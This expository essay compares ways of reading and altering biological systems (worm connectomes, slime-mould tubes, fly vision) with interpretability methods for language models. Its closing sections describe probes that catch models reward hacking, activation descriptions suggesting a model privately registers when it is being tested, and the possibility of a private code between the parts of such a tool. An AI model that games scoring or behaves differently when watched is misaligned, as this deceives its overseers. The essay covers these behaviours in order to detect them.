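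Hidden differences also make it harder to write with chemicals, because the same dose can affect two similar-looking circuits differently. Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, simulated 200 networks that control a four-legged gait, with ion-channel settings that differed by up to a factor of five. A controller adjusted each neuron's ion channels until the neuron's overall excitability reached a target, rather than by a fixed amount. All 200 networks switched from a gallop to a trot with no change in wiring. A version with only one controlling neuron for each gait produced no stable gait, so the wiring still mattered. Nobody can adjust a real neuron's channels this directly, but an investigator can measure each animal's response and change the dose accordingly.

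### A map of possible messages

A map of chemical signalling could help an investigator decide which of the worm's 300 peptides to test. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) built one from existing data. They linked one neuron to another if the first has an active gene for a peptide, the second has an active gene for a matching receptor, and the peptide could plausibly travel between them.

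To find matching pairs, they used a screen in which researchers had tested more than 55,000 combinations of peptide and receptor outside the worm. They kept 92 pairings of a peptide gene with a receptor gene, in which a fairly low concentration of the peptide activated the receptor to half its maximum. Single-cell RNA sequencing showed which neurons each gene was active in. To decide how much RNA counts as an active gene, the team compared the results at several thresholds with worms engineered to glow wherever one of 26 chosen genes was active. The results at the strictest threshold matched the glowing worms well.

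The researchers concluded that the peptides travel beyond the neurons in direct contact with their source, because 21 of the 23 receptors they checked also appeared in neurons that touched no neuron making the matching peptide. This argument assumes that neurons don't make receptors they never use, but imaging studies have also found peptides acting over longer distances.

A cautious version of the map links only neurons that run through the same nerve bundle. It still connects 34% of all possible pairs, or about 31,000, compared with 2.5% for synapses. Only 5% of these links join neurons that also share a synapse. One pair of neurons, called CAN, has no chemical synapses, but the map connects it to much of the nervous system.

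Each link means only that one neuron could signal to another. A neuron may make RNA for a peptide but little of the peptide itself, or it may release the peptide only in certain circumstances. The peptide may also break down or become too dilute before it reaches the receptor. Judging by the crab experiments, even a peptide that does arrive may have little effect unless other hormones are present. The map must also be missing some links, since the researchers had a matching peptide for only 51 of the worm's roughly 150 known or likely peptide receptors.

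Because the map connects a third of all neuron pairs, a link is also only a weak clue about where to look. The map is more useful for planning an experiment on a particular pair. An investigator could stimulate the first neuron, check whether the second responds, and repeat the test after silencing the receptor gene. If the response disappears and the second neuron otherwise works normally, that is good evidence that the first neuron signals to the second through that receptor.

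### How gene activity led researchers to try sound

Chemical measurements can also suggest a different channel to try. *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality in cells* (Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) compared gene activity in xenobots with that in frog embryos of the same age. The xenobots were the simplest kind, balls of embryonic skin cells that form without sculpting or genetic changes. A single xenobot contains too little RNA to sequence, so each of the three xenobot samples combined 50 xenobots. The three embryo samples combined ten embryos each.

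A xenobot consists only of skin cells, so skin genes would look more active in it than in a whole embryo even if nothing had changed in the cells. The researchers therefore excluded from the comparison every gene known to be active in the relevant kinds of embryonic skin cell. That left 537 genes that were more active in xenobots. One group of these is associated with perceiving sound and touch, and includes genes for inner-ear proteins. Xenobots have no ears or neurons, so the researchers had little other reason to expect a response to sound.

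They placed each xenobot in a dish and filmed it for ten minutes without vibration, ten with vibration at 300 cycles per second, and ten more without. They had reduced the vibration beforehand until they could see no movement in the liquid. Before the vibration, the xenobots mostly moved in circles. During it, the peak speed of all seven as a group rose significantly, and their paths became straighter. Afterwards, the xenobots went back to circling.

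Two control groups did not respond. Nine xenobots that were one day old stayed still. They were about the same size but had not yet grown the tiny hairs they swim with, so the vibration was not simply pushing xenobots around. Five embryos, which do have the hairs, kept moving as before, which suggests that vibration doesn't affect the hairs directly. This second control is weaker because the researchers had given the embryos, but not the xenobots, tricaine, an anaesthetic that blocks sensory responses as well as muscle movement. The drug might explain why the embryos didn't respond. Testing xenobots in tricaine would help to settle this.

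Even if the xenobots do sense the vibration, the experiment doesn't show that the hearing-related genes are responsible. Pai and colleagues have not identified the mechanism, and silencing some of the genes would be a direct test. It is also unclear how well gene activity predicts what xenobots respond to, because they might respond to many stimuli for which they have no unusually active genes. Researchers would need to try a range of stimuli and see whether those suggested by gene activity produce responses more often than the others. The approach did work as a way to choose one experiment from a very long list, since it led the researchers to a stimulus that they can switch on and off without touching the cells.

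### Moving memories between animals

The boldest claim about chemical channels is that a molecule can carry a memory from one animal to another. In 1962, James McConnell, who had also reported that planarians keep memories after losing their heads, published evidence that untrained planarians could acquire a memory by eating trained ones. In 1965, researchers reported that RNA from trained rats could transfer learned behaviour to untrained rats. The same journal published a failed replication within the year, and more failures followed. Critics suggested that the recipients had been affected by the donors' stress or arousal from training rather than by a transferred memory. Kelso and colleagues' recent failure to train planarians also makes it less certain that McConnell's donors had learned anything.

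Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*, revived the idea with sea slugs. A slug withdraws its siphon, a small fleshy spout, when touched. After two days of electric shocks to the tail, it keeps the siphon withdrawn for much longer. The researchers extracted RNA from the nervous systems of shocked and unshocked slugs and injected it into slugs that had received no shocks. A day later, they touched each recipient's siphon and timed its response. The person timing the responses did not know which treatment each slug had received.

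| Slugs | Number | Average withdrawal (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Not shocked | 31 | 1.2 |
| Shocked | 34 | 56.4 |
| Injected with RNA from unshocked slugs | 7 | 5.4 |
| Injected with RNA from shocked slugs | 7 | 38.0 |
| Injected with RNA from shocked slugs, then an inactive solution | 3 | 35.7 |
| Injected with RNA from shocked slugs, then a drug that blocks DNA methylation | 7 | 1.4 |

The groups were small, but the difference was large. DNA methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags to DNA, is also necessary for the lasting effect of real shocks, so the RNA seems to act partly through the same mechanism. The researchers also added RNA to neurons in a dish. RNA from shocked slugs made sensory neurons fire more readily, but not motor neurons, and shocks have the same selective effect in living slugs. The RNA greatly strengthened five of the 32 synapses tested between the two kinds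 of neuron, but the average change did not differ significantly from that in the control groups.

These results make it unlikely that any injection of RNA would have had the same effect, but they don't show that the RNA carried a memory of anything in particular. The slugs' transferred response was sensitisation, a simple form of learning that involves no association between two events. RNA released by stress or injury could make a recipient more reactive without containing any record of what had happened to the donor. The drug would block that effect too if sensitisation always depends on methylation.

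The researchers could have tested this explanation using the batches of slugs that did not become sensitised after the shocks, but they excluded them without extracting their RNA. If that RNA had also lengthened the recipients' withdrawal, the cause would more likely have been the shocks themselves than a stored memory. A stronger test would use a memory with specific content. Researchers could train one group of donors to expect a shock after a light and another to expect it after a touch, with the same number of lights, touches and shocks in each group. If recipients reacted more strongly only to the signal that had predicted shocks for their own donors, general sensitisation could not explain the result.

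The 2019 review *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* calls the slug experiment the strongest challenge yet to the standard view that synapses store long-term memories, but David Glanzman, who co-wrote the review, also led the slug research. *An Emerging Role for RNA in a Memory-Like Behavioral Effect in Aplysia* (Carney, 2018), a summary for the journal that published the experiment, uses the more cautious term "memory-like", which fits the evidence better. RNA appears to be a channel for changing how reactive a slug is, but Bédécarrats and colleagues did not establish which RNA molecules are responsible, how they get into neurons, or whether anyone could read a particular experience from them.

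## Bodily form and wiring: what structure records and what it leaves out

Voltage and chemistry can change from minute to minute, so an investigator who samples them at the wrong time may miss the state she is looking for. Form usually changes more slowly. The width of a tree ring, for example, still reflects a dry summer decades later. An investigator can measure it without having been present during the drought or getting the tree to do anything, and may need only a photograph or a preserved specimen.

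Bodily form reveals little about an organism's present state. A tree's rings don't show whether it is short of water today. Animals with the same anatomy can be in different states. Some flatworms, for example, looked normal but regrew two heads when cut. Similarly, a nervous system's wiring shows which neurons are in contact but not what they are doing.

### A slime mould's record of food

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell visible to the naked eye. Its body is a network of tubes whose walls contract rhythmically, pumping fluid back and forth. It has no neurons, yet it can find the shortest path through a maze and choose between food sources within 10 to 20 minutes.

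Kramar and Alim (2021), in *Encoding memory in tube diameter hierarchy of living flow network*, placed food beside a network that was moving in another direction. Within 45 minutes the network had reorganised to face the food, and it then moved to it and ate. After about five hours it had almost finished the food and was foraging again, but a ring of thick tubes still marked the food's location.

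The researchers analysed the first 45 minutes in a network of 2,165 tubes to see how the record forms. Tubes near the food widened, some to twice their original diameter, while many farther away shrank. The new pattern was in place within about 15 minutes and lasted until the end of the recording.

The widening spread from the food at about 15 micrometres per second, which matches the speed of particles carried by the fluid. At that speed, a substance would cross a 5-millimetre network in under six minutes. By diffusion alone, a small molecule would need about a day and a half, while a change in pressure would arrive far sooner. Kramar and Alim therefore propose that the food triggers the release of a substance that softens the tube walls, and that the flow carries this softener through the network. Softened tubes widen, and because the amount of fluid is fixed, other tubes have to shrink.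 In their model, the stiffness of a wall is:

E = E₀ − δE × c / (c₀ + c)

Here c is the average concentration of softener, E₀ is the wall's stiffness without softener, and δE is the most stiffness the wall can lose. When c equals c₀, the wall has lost half of δE. The researchers set δE at a quarter of E₀ and chose the other values so that the wall lost at most about a fifth of its stiffness.

The model predicts that tubes near the food widen at once. Tubes farther away should first shrink, as fluid moves into the softened tubes, and widen only when the softener reaches them. This delay should be longer when the network contracts more slowly, because the fluid then moves more slowly. The tubes showed both patterns, and the delay grew as predicted across four contraction rates. However, the evidence on delay is weaker than the number of tubes suggests, because tubes in one network share fluid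 and so are not independent. The slowest rate also contributed only 45 tubes.

Nobody has identified the softener. Kramar and Alim suggest ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy, because earlier work found twice as high a concentration of it at the slime mould's advancing front as at the back. A researcher could test ATP, or any other candidate, by injecting it with no food nearby and checking whether the tubes widen in the same pattern.

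### Whether the record steers later movement

A thick tube left by a meal is a memory only if it affects what the slime mould does later. Kramar and Alim propose that fluid moves faster through thick tubes, so the softener from a new source of food reaches them sooner. The thick tubes nearest the food therefore keep their width and carry more of the body's mass towards it, so the traces of earlier meals affect how quickly the network can turn towards the next one.

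The researchers supported this by comparing thick tubes at different distances from new food. Those close to it barely shrank and then recovered, while the thin tubes beside them shrank drastically. An even thicker tube far from the food lost about half its diameter. Existing widths therefore affect the response to a new meal, and the meal can weaken older traces as well as strengthen them.

But Kramar and Alim treated existing thick tubes as traces of earlier meals and did not create any traces themselves. They call a direct test "futile" because no two networks are identical, but researchers handle the same problem in flatworms by comparing groups. Researchers could feed some networks on the left and others on the right, chosen at random, then offer every network food on both sides and record which way each one moves. Kramar and Alim also note that the networks keep moving and reorganising,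 which is harder to avoid and could alter the record before the test. A University of Bremen physicist told Scientific American that the work shows a mechanism for "something like memory", which is a fair description until somebody runs the direct test.

Tube widths are probably not the slime mould's only record. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould cognition, describes several forms of memory in the species. According to *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, it may also use its own secretions to avoid places it has already explored. A photograph of the body would miss this trail, and moving the slime mould to a clean dish would remove the trail without changing its tubes. *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum* calls the physical basis of its memory "still controversial" and discusses the cell's internal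 scaffolding as another candidate.

Even where tube widths record meals, they may not record each one separately. Each new meal changes the pattern left by earlier ones, so one large meal and two smaller ones might leave similar tubes. An investigator can photograph the network repeatedly to tell them apart, but she then loses the advantage of needing only one image.

### What a worm's wiring fails to predict

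A *connectome* is a map of the anatomical connections between the neurons in a nervous system. It shows which neurons could affect one another directly, but often not how strong or fast the effect would be, or whether it would be excitatory or inhibitory. The roundworm *C. elegans* has the most complete connectome, so it is the best animal for testing how well wiring predicts activity.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated the neurons in the worm's head one at a time. They engineered worms whose neurons contained a light-sensitive protein, a sensor that glows when calcium levels rise, and coloured markers for telling the neurons apart. Every 30 seconds, a laser activated one neuron for up to half a second while a microscope recorded the rest. In 113 animals, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of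 all the pairs in the head.

The researchers called a pair of neurons functionally connected if stimulating one reliably changed the activity of the other, and 1,310 pairs (6%) met this standard. With so many pairs, the usual 5% threshold would have produced about 1,170 false positives even if no neuron affected any other. They instead limited the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false results among the positives, to 5%, so no more than about 65 of the 1,310 connections should be false. Many of the remaining 94% of pairs showed too little consistent evidence either way, so they cannot all be counted as unconnected.

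Directly wired neurons were more likely to be functionally connected, but a large fraction of directly wired pairs reliably showed no response. Many neurons also responded to others with which they had no direct contact. On average, functionally connected neurons were 2.1 steps apart in the wiring diagram. Some of these signals probably passed through other neurons, so synapse counts for single pairs would not be a fair prediction of what the experiment measured.

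Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. Their model took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign from gene activity, and used common assumptions about timing. They stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the predicted responses with the real ones using a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (model's total squared error) / (total squared error from always guessing the average)

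A perfect model has an R² of 1, one that does only as well as guessing the average has an R² of 0, and one that does worse has a negative R². Suppose three pairs respond with strengths 1, 2 and 3. Guessing the average, 2, every time gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, for a total of 2. A model that predicted 3, 2 and 1 would have squared errors of 4, 0 and 4, for a total of 8, so its R² would be 1 − 8/2 = −3.

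The worm model's R² was below zero, even after the researchers multiplied all its predictions by the single number that fitted best. They did not add a constant, so the scaled prediction was still zero wherever the model predicted no response. The wiring could therefore carry some information about the responses despite the negative R². Pairs for which the model predicted large responses did tend to respond more strongly than the others, but the model poorly predicted how strongly a particular pair would respond.

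One possible reason is that the model had the wrong signs and strengths for its connections. When the researchers fitted these to their own measurements, using only connections in the connectome, the agreement improved but remained poor. This suggested that some signals were travelling outside the wiring.

To test this, they repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms with a defect in releasing neuropeptides and monoamines from storage packets called dense-core vesicles. If these chemicals caused part of the mismatch, the wiring should predict the mutants' responses better than those of normal worms. The wiring did predict the mutants' responses better, but the agreement was still poor.

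The neuron RID is a clearer example. It has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. In normal worms, all three responded strongly, but in the mutants their responses were weaker or absent. The three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to them rely on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms, so a wired explanation is unlikely.

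The researchers found another 53 pairs that were connected in normal worms but reliably unconnected in the mutants. Most of these pairs have the matching peptides and receptors that a map of possible peptide links would require. Their signals were about as fast as those of other pairs, so peptides can do more than slowly adjust how neurons respond.

Randi and colleagues also tested how well each description predicted which neurons became more or less active together in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts did badly, the simulated connectome did somewhat better, and the atlas of measured responses did best. The atlas's predictions were much better when the researchers simulated activity driven by six selected neurons instead of by all of them. Selecting neurons gave the atlas some freedom to fit the data, but the researchers could also do this for the anatomical model, which did best when every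 neuron drove the network.

The atlas was recorded from immobilised worms of an engineered strain that is sluggish even when free to move, at about 0.02 millimetres per second compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Many pairs of neurons responded on some trials and not on others, and the direction of the response sometimes changed. Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, describe the wiring as relatively stable, while the links between neurons' activity change with behaviour and internal state. An atlas of averages may therefore miss connections that work only in certain states, such as hunger.

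### What a known task adds

Wiring was far more useful in the visual system of the fruit fly. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the circuits that detect motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which left only 734 unknown numbers. Each type of neuron had two, for its response speed and resting voltage, and each kind of connection had one, for the strength of a single synapse.

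The researchers trained the model to detect motion in video clips, adjusting these numbers to reduce its errors. They used no recordings of neural activity to do this. A separate program estimated motion from the model neurons' activity. It received only the activity at a single moment, so it could not detect motion by itself, and the model neurons had to compare past and present.

The team trained 50 models in this way and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. The median of the ten models' predictions was correct for all 32 cell types already known to respond more strongly to either light or dark. The models also predicted that two groups of neurons, T4 and T5, detect motion.

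To find out what each source of information contributed, Lappalainen and colleagues removed parts of it and compared the predictions.

| What the model had | Light or dark preference | Whether T4 and T5 detect direction | Which direction they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and the task | Good | Good | Good |
| Full wiring but random settings and no task | Good | Poor | Poor |
| The task and wiring without synapse counts | Good | Good | Poor |
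| The task and only the links between cell types | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The match on light and dark is mostly due to the wiring and the signs of the connections, since a model with random settings also made good predictions. Training on the task was necessary to predict responses to the direction of motion. To detect motion, a circuit has to compare light in one place now with light in a neighbouring place a moment ago, so it must delay one input. The wiring shows where each input comes from but not how long it takes to arrive. Training finds delays that let the circuit detect motion. In the trained models, T4 neurons received fast excitation and delayed inhibition, as experiments had found in real flies.

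Even so, the task did not fully determine how each cell type responded. The 50 models fell into three groups according to whether a cell type called T4c preferred upward motion, downward motion or neither. Real T4c cells prefer upward motion. The upward group had the lowest average error on the task, but the downward group's error was only about 0.4% higher.

The worm and fly results are less contradictory than they look. The fly models had to predict which stimuli each type of cell prefers, whereas the worm model had to predict the size of the response in thousands of individual pairs of neurons. The fly's visual system also repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times, so a few parameters can describe many neurons. Lappalainen and colleagues' model succeeded without electrical synapses or neuromodulators, which suggests that these matter less for the responses tested, but doesn't show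 that they matter little elsewhere in the fly.

An investigator of an unfamiliar system could not easily copy the method. Researchers knew from decades of study that this part of the fly detects motion, but she is often still trying to find out what her system does. Knowing the task without the wiring would not be enough either. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) reports that artificial networks can perform the same task equally well with very different internal activity.

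She would also need to check that the wiring contributes, by comparing it with scrambled wiring. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, shows how such a comparison can mislead. Using the fly model, Dhiman first found that a network with the real wiring learned to detect motion faster than one with random wiring, with an error of 0.514 after five training steps compared with 0.698. But both networks had started from settings already trained on the real wiring. When both started from the same untrained settings, the difference almost disappeared.

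Dhiman also used a stricter control, which swapped the end points of connections but kept the number into and out of each neuron. This removed a remaining difference in the networks' overall activity. However, the swaps altered at most a third of the connections, so most of the fly's real wiring remained. Dhiman's training runs lasted no more than ten steps and tested how quickly the networks learned, not whether they predicted the activity of real neurons. They therefore don't contradict Lappalainen and colleagues' main result.

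### Which neurons to record

T4c also shows that a recording can supply information missing from the wiring and the task. Measuring the neuron's preference for upward motion would be enough to discard the other two groups of models. The remaining models would also correctly predict whether two of its input neurons, Mi4 and Mi9, prefer light or dark, although nobody had recorded from those neurons for this purpose.

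Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a general theory of when wiring can be used to predict neural activity. They simulated pairs of networks. One, the "teacher", stands for a real nervous system. The other, the "student", has the same wiring but not the same settings for individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to its inputs. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the others. Some of the teachers used real wiring from two fly circuits, one that controls movement in larvae and one that tracks head direction in adults.

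In a talk on *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran explains that the wiring is often not enough to determine a network's activity, even if the network performs a known task. Suppose, for example, that neurons P and Q inhibit each other through the same number of synapses. Whichever neuron is more excitable becomes active and silences the other. The wiring is the same in either case, so an investigator can't tell from it which neuron is active.

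Recording P would show which of the two neurons is active. If P also excites a thousand other neurons, and Q excites a different thousand, the same recording shows which thousand are active. Without the wiring diagram, it would reveal nothing about the other 2,001 neurons. Ten independent circuits of this kind would have 1,024 possible patterns of activity, and the investigator would need ten recordings, one per circuit, to identify the current pattern.

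In the invented circuit, the number of recordings needed depends on how many independent patterns there are, not on how many neurons take part in them. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar likewise found that the minimum number of recorded neurons in their networks depended on the *dimensionality* of the activity, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe it. With enough recordings, students that had the wiring predicted the unrecorded neurons well above chance, while students without it did not succeed.

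It also matters which neuron is recorded. Suppose P and Q excite a neuron R equally. R will be active whichever of them wins, so recording R doesn't reveal the winner, whereas recording P provides one bit of information if the two outcomes are equally likely. Investigators can use Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory to estimate which recordings would most improve predictions of the rest of the network. They can then rank places to record within a channel, much as they can rank channels by expected information gain.

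But the teachers were simulations, and each student had the complete wiring. In a real worm, the student would have no connections for the peptides that RID releases. It might still match the recorded neurons by giving them the wrong settings, and then predict the others poorly. The theory is also less informative about circuits in which nearly every neuron connects to every other. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. When 10% of the possible connections existed, models with the right wiring but unknown connection strengths predicted activity well, with a typical correlation of 0.85. At 80%, the correlation fell to 0.38, because there were many more strengths to get wrong. Adding even noisy estimates of the strengths raised it above 0.9.

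### How to combine structure with activity

These results suggest using structure to limit the possible explanations, then recording activity to choose among those that remain. The investigator starts with a structural map because it stays useful for many later experiments. She then builds several models that fit the map but differ in the settings it leaves open, and records from the neurons for which the models' predictions differ most.

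*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (Morrison and Young, 2025) similarly combines wiring with recordings, in a model of 15 worm neurons involved in crawling. The connectome determines which synapses can exist, and the recordings supply the sign and strength of each one. The model reproduces the worm's irregular switching between forward and backward movement. But it also receives the recorded activity of 112 other neurons as input, which may account for much of the timing. Running it with the same inputs and scrambled wiring would show how much the connectome adds.

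The structure of a body, like that of a nervous system, shows what activity is possible but not what is happening. A photograph of a slime mould shows which tubes could carry fluid quickly, but not how fast the fluid is moving. If two networks have similar tubes, filming their contractions would show which one is likely to respond to food sooner.

Structure can also suggest where to intervene. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* analyses the fly's wiring and predicts that small groups of neurons work almost independently. Stimulating one group would therefore have little effect on the rest of the brain, making each group a manageable target for an experiment. Stimulating or silencing neurons one at a time may still miss some of their roles. *ApproxBrain* (2026) distinguishes neurons that a model can do without from those that it can lose individually but not together. Wiring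 and cell type don't determine which are which, so an investigator would have to silence neurons in combination to find out.

She should also check the result against recordings left out of the fitting. If the model fails to predict them, the settings may be wrong, or the map may be missing a channel. Randi and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities in the worm by first fitting the signs and strengths, then disabling a form of chemical release that the map didn't include. An investigator studying an unfamiliar tissue could do the same with any signals she can block, starting with those that could reach cells the map shows as unconnected.

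## Which channels an artificial neural network offers

An investigator who runs a language model on her own computer can be sure that her map of it includes every channel, whereas she can never be sure of this for a worm's nervous system. She can copy the file that holds the model's *weights*, the numbers fixed by training that determine how it computes, and record all of its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing one input. She still has to find out which of those numbers, if any, encode a preference or a goal.

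A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. At each token, a series of layers transforms a list of thousands of numbers, and the final list determines which token is likely to come next. The investigator can choose from five channels.

| Channel | How to read it | How to write it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Ask questions and collect many answers | Change the input, or supply the start of the answer |
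| Written reasoning | Read the text the model produces before its answer | Edit that text and let the model continue from it |
| Activations | Record them at a chosen layer and token | Add to them or replace them during processing |
| Weights | Copy the file, or compare it with an earlier version | Train the model further |
| Training data | Search it | Add or remove texts and train again |

Companies that sell access to a model usually let customers use only the first channel and sometimes part of the second. Training data, unlike the other channels, is a record of the model's past, like a laboratory's notes on which dish a flatworm ate in. Written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence because newer models can solve more problems without it.

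### How well the channels match those of living things

Outputs correspond closely to behaviour, with the advantage that the investigator can restart a model from the same state before every test.

Activations are the nearest thing to electrical activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has made this comparison, and questions the company's description of what activations encode as "thoughts". Because activations depend on the current text and don't outlast the conversation, they resemble a neuron's spikes more than the slow voltage patterns in flatworms, such as a depolarised tail that persists for months.

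Weights correspond to wiring, but unlike the worm's connectome, they specify the strength and sign of every connection. Anyone with the complete weights can run the network and reproduce its activity without estimating any missing settings, but it is difficult to interpret what that activity means.

Artificial neural networks have no clear counterpart to chemical signalling. The closest equivalent to a neuromodulator may be a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions placed before a conversation, which can alter every later answer without changing a weight. But a system prompt acts through the same connections as any other text, whereas a neuromodulator can reach neurons that have no synaptic connection to the cell that released it. Researchers can also add a fixed set of numbers to the activations at every token, much as they might add a drug to a worm's water, but the network has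 no process for doing this itself. A map of the weights therefore doesn't leave out a separate signalling route, as the worm's wiring diagram left out peptides.

### Probes, features and steering

A *linear probe* tests whether activations contain one particular piece of information. The researcher collects activations from texts that she has already labelled, for instance as honest or deceptive, and finds the weighted sum that best separates the two groups:

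score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations at one layer and token, w₁ to wₙ are the probe's weights, and b sets the threshold. The probe assigns one label if the score is above zero and the other if it is below.

If each activation list has 4,000 numbers, a probe can almost always find a weighted sum that separates 1,000 examples perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Researchers therefore have to test the probe on new examples. Even if it succeeds, this shows only that the activations vary with the label, and the network may not use that information. A working probe takes little compute to run. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports using probes to detect, in real time, models that exploit the way a task is scored instead of doing the task.

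Researchers have to know what they are looking for before they can label examples for a probe. A *sparse autoencoder* avoids this by building a dictionary of patterns, called features, from unlabelled activations:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a feature, each f is the strength of that feature in the current activation, and training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. A network seems to represent more concepts than there are numbers in each list, so the concepts overlap, and a good dictionary separates them. After training, a person or another model names each feature by looking at the texts where it is strongest. Šekrst and Geld point out that training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so the features need not be meaningful. A name can also describe something that tends to accompany the feature rather than the feature itself.

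A *logit lens* applies the model's last step, which turns activations into predicted tokens, to an earlier layer. This gives a rough list of the words the model would predict from that layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a more elaborate related method, the Jacobian lens, and an improvement to it that more reliably identifies the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

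Reading methods like these need a writing test, and *steering* provides one. A researcher records activations for two contrasting sets of texts, subtracts one average from the other, and adds the difference to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the difference and α sets how strongly to apply it. Too large an α disrupts everything, as too strong an electric current does in an animal.

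Šekrst and Geld describe a good example of a writing test from Anthropic's work on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that a feature for Texas was active before it answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A general disturbance would be very unlikely to produce the capital of the substituted state. The features came from a second network trained to imitate the original model. This second network might compute its answers differently, but the new answer came from the original model.

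### Describing activations in words

Features and probes limit the investigator to a fixed list of concepts, so several groups have trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations. This oracle could retrieve hidden knowledge that was in the other model's weights but not in the input.

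Researchers train an oracle on activations whose content they already know, and it may guess when given others. The wording of a question can also influence the oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. When they asked one oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

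Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' alternative uses no questions and needs no known answers. A *natural language autoencoder* has two parts, both made from the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a short description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recreate the activation.
3. Training adjusts both parts to make the recreated activation closer to the original.

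The score is calculated like R² in the worm study, so a perfect copy would score 1. The first stage of training, on summaries of text, brought the score to about 0.3–0.4, and the full method reached 0.6–0.8.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be good enough to recreate an activation without being true. A postcode, for example, identifies a street without describing it. In principle, the part that writes the descriptions and the part that reconstructs activations from them could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words. Deleting true statements about the text also lowered the scores more, on average, than deleting false ones.

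The descriptions contain many false statements. One was that a text mentioned a particular collection of Korean royal records, when the text was about Korean historical records but never named that collection. Statements about themes were more reliable than those about details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these statements against the text, but they couldn't do that for a statement about what the model was planning, so they used steering instead.

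In one experiment, the model was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, turned both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The second line then ended with the new rhyme about half the time. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might only have made that word more likely.

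A second experiment avoided this problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, although the edit didn't mention any particular answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description had captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice, but point out that a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards one kind of output, would respond to steering in the same way.

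The researchers then looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without saying so. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as positive if any description referred to testing. To check for false positives, they did the same with 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work. Two (4%) were positive, both of them conversations about designing tests. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were positive, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

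A 4% false-positive rate is low for a method that gives each transcript 50 chances to be positive. If the tokens were independent, it would mean about one false positive per 1,200 tokens. But with only 50 control transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be above 10%, so an evaluation that barely exceeds 5% provides little evidence. The researchers got better evidence by making test questions more realistic, after which the share of positive transcripts fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations they tried. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but it could represent artificial wording or a benchmark's format instead of a belief about being tested.

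Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless reorganised its research around methods of this kind. It used to aim mainly at a full account of how networks work, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it now favours work likely to affect safety within about 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving practical. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its outputs may not reveal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

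### A search for one hidden objective

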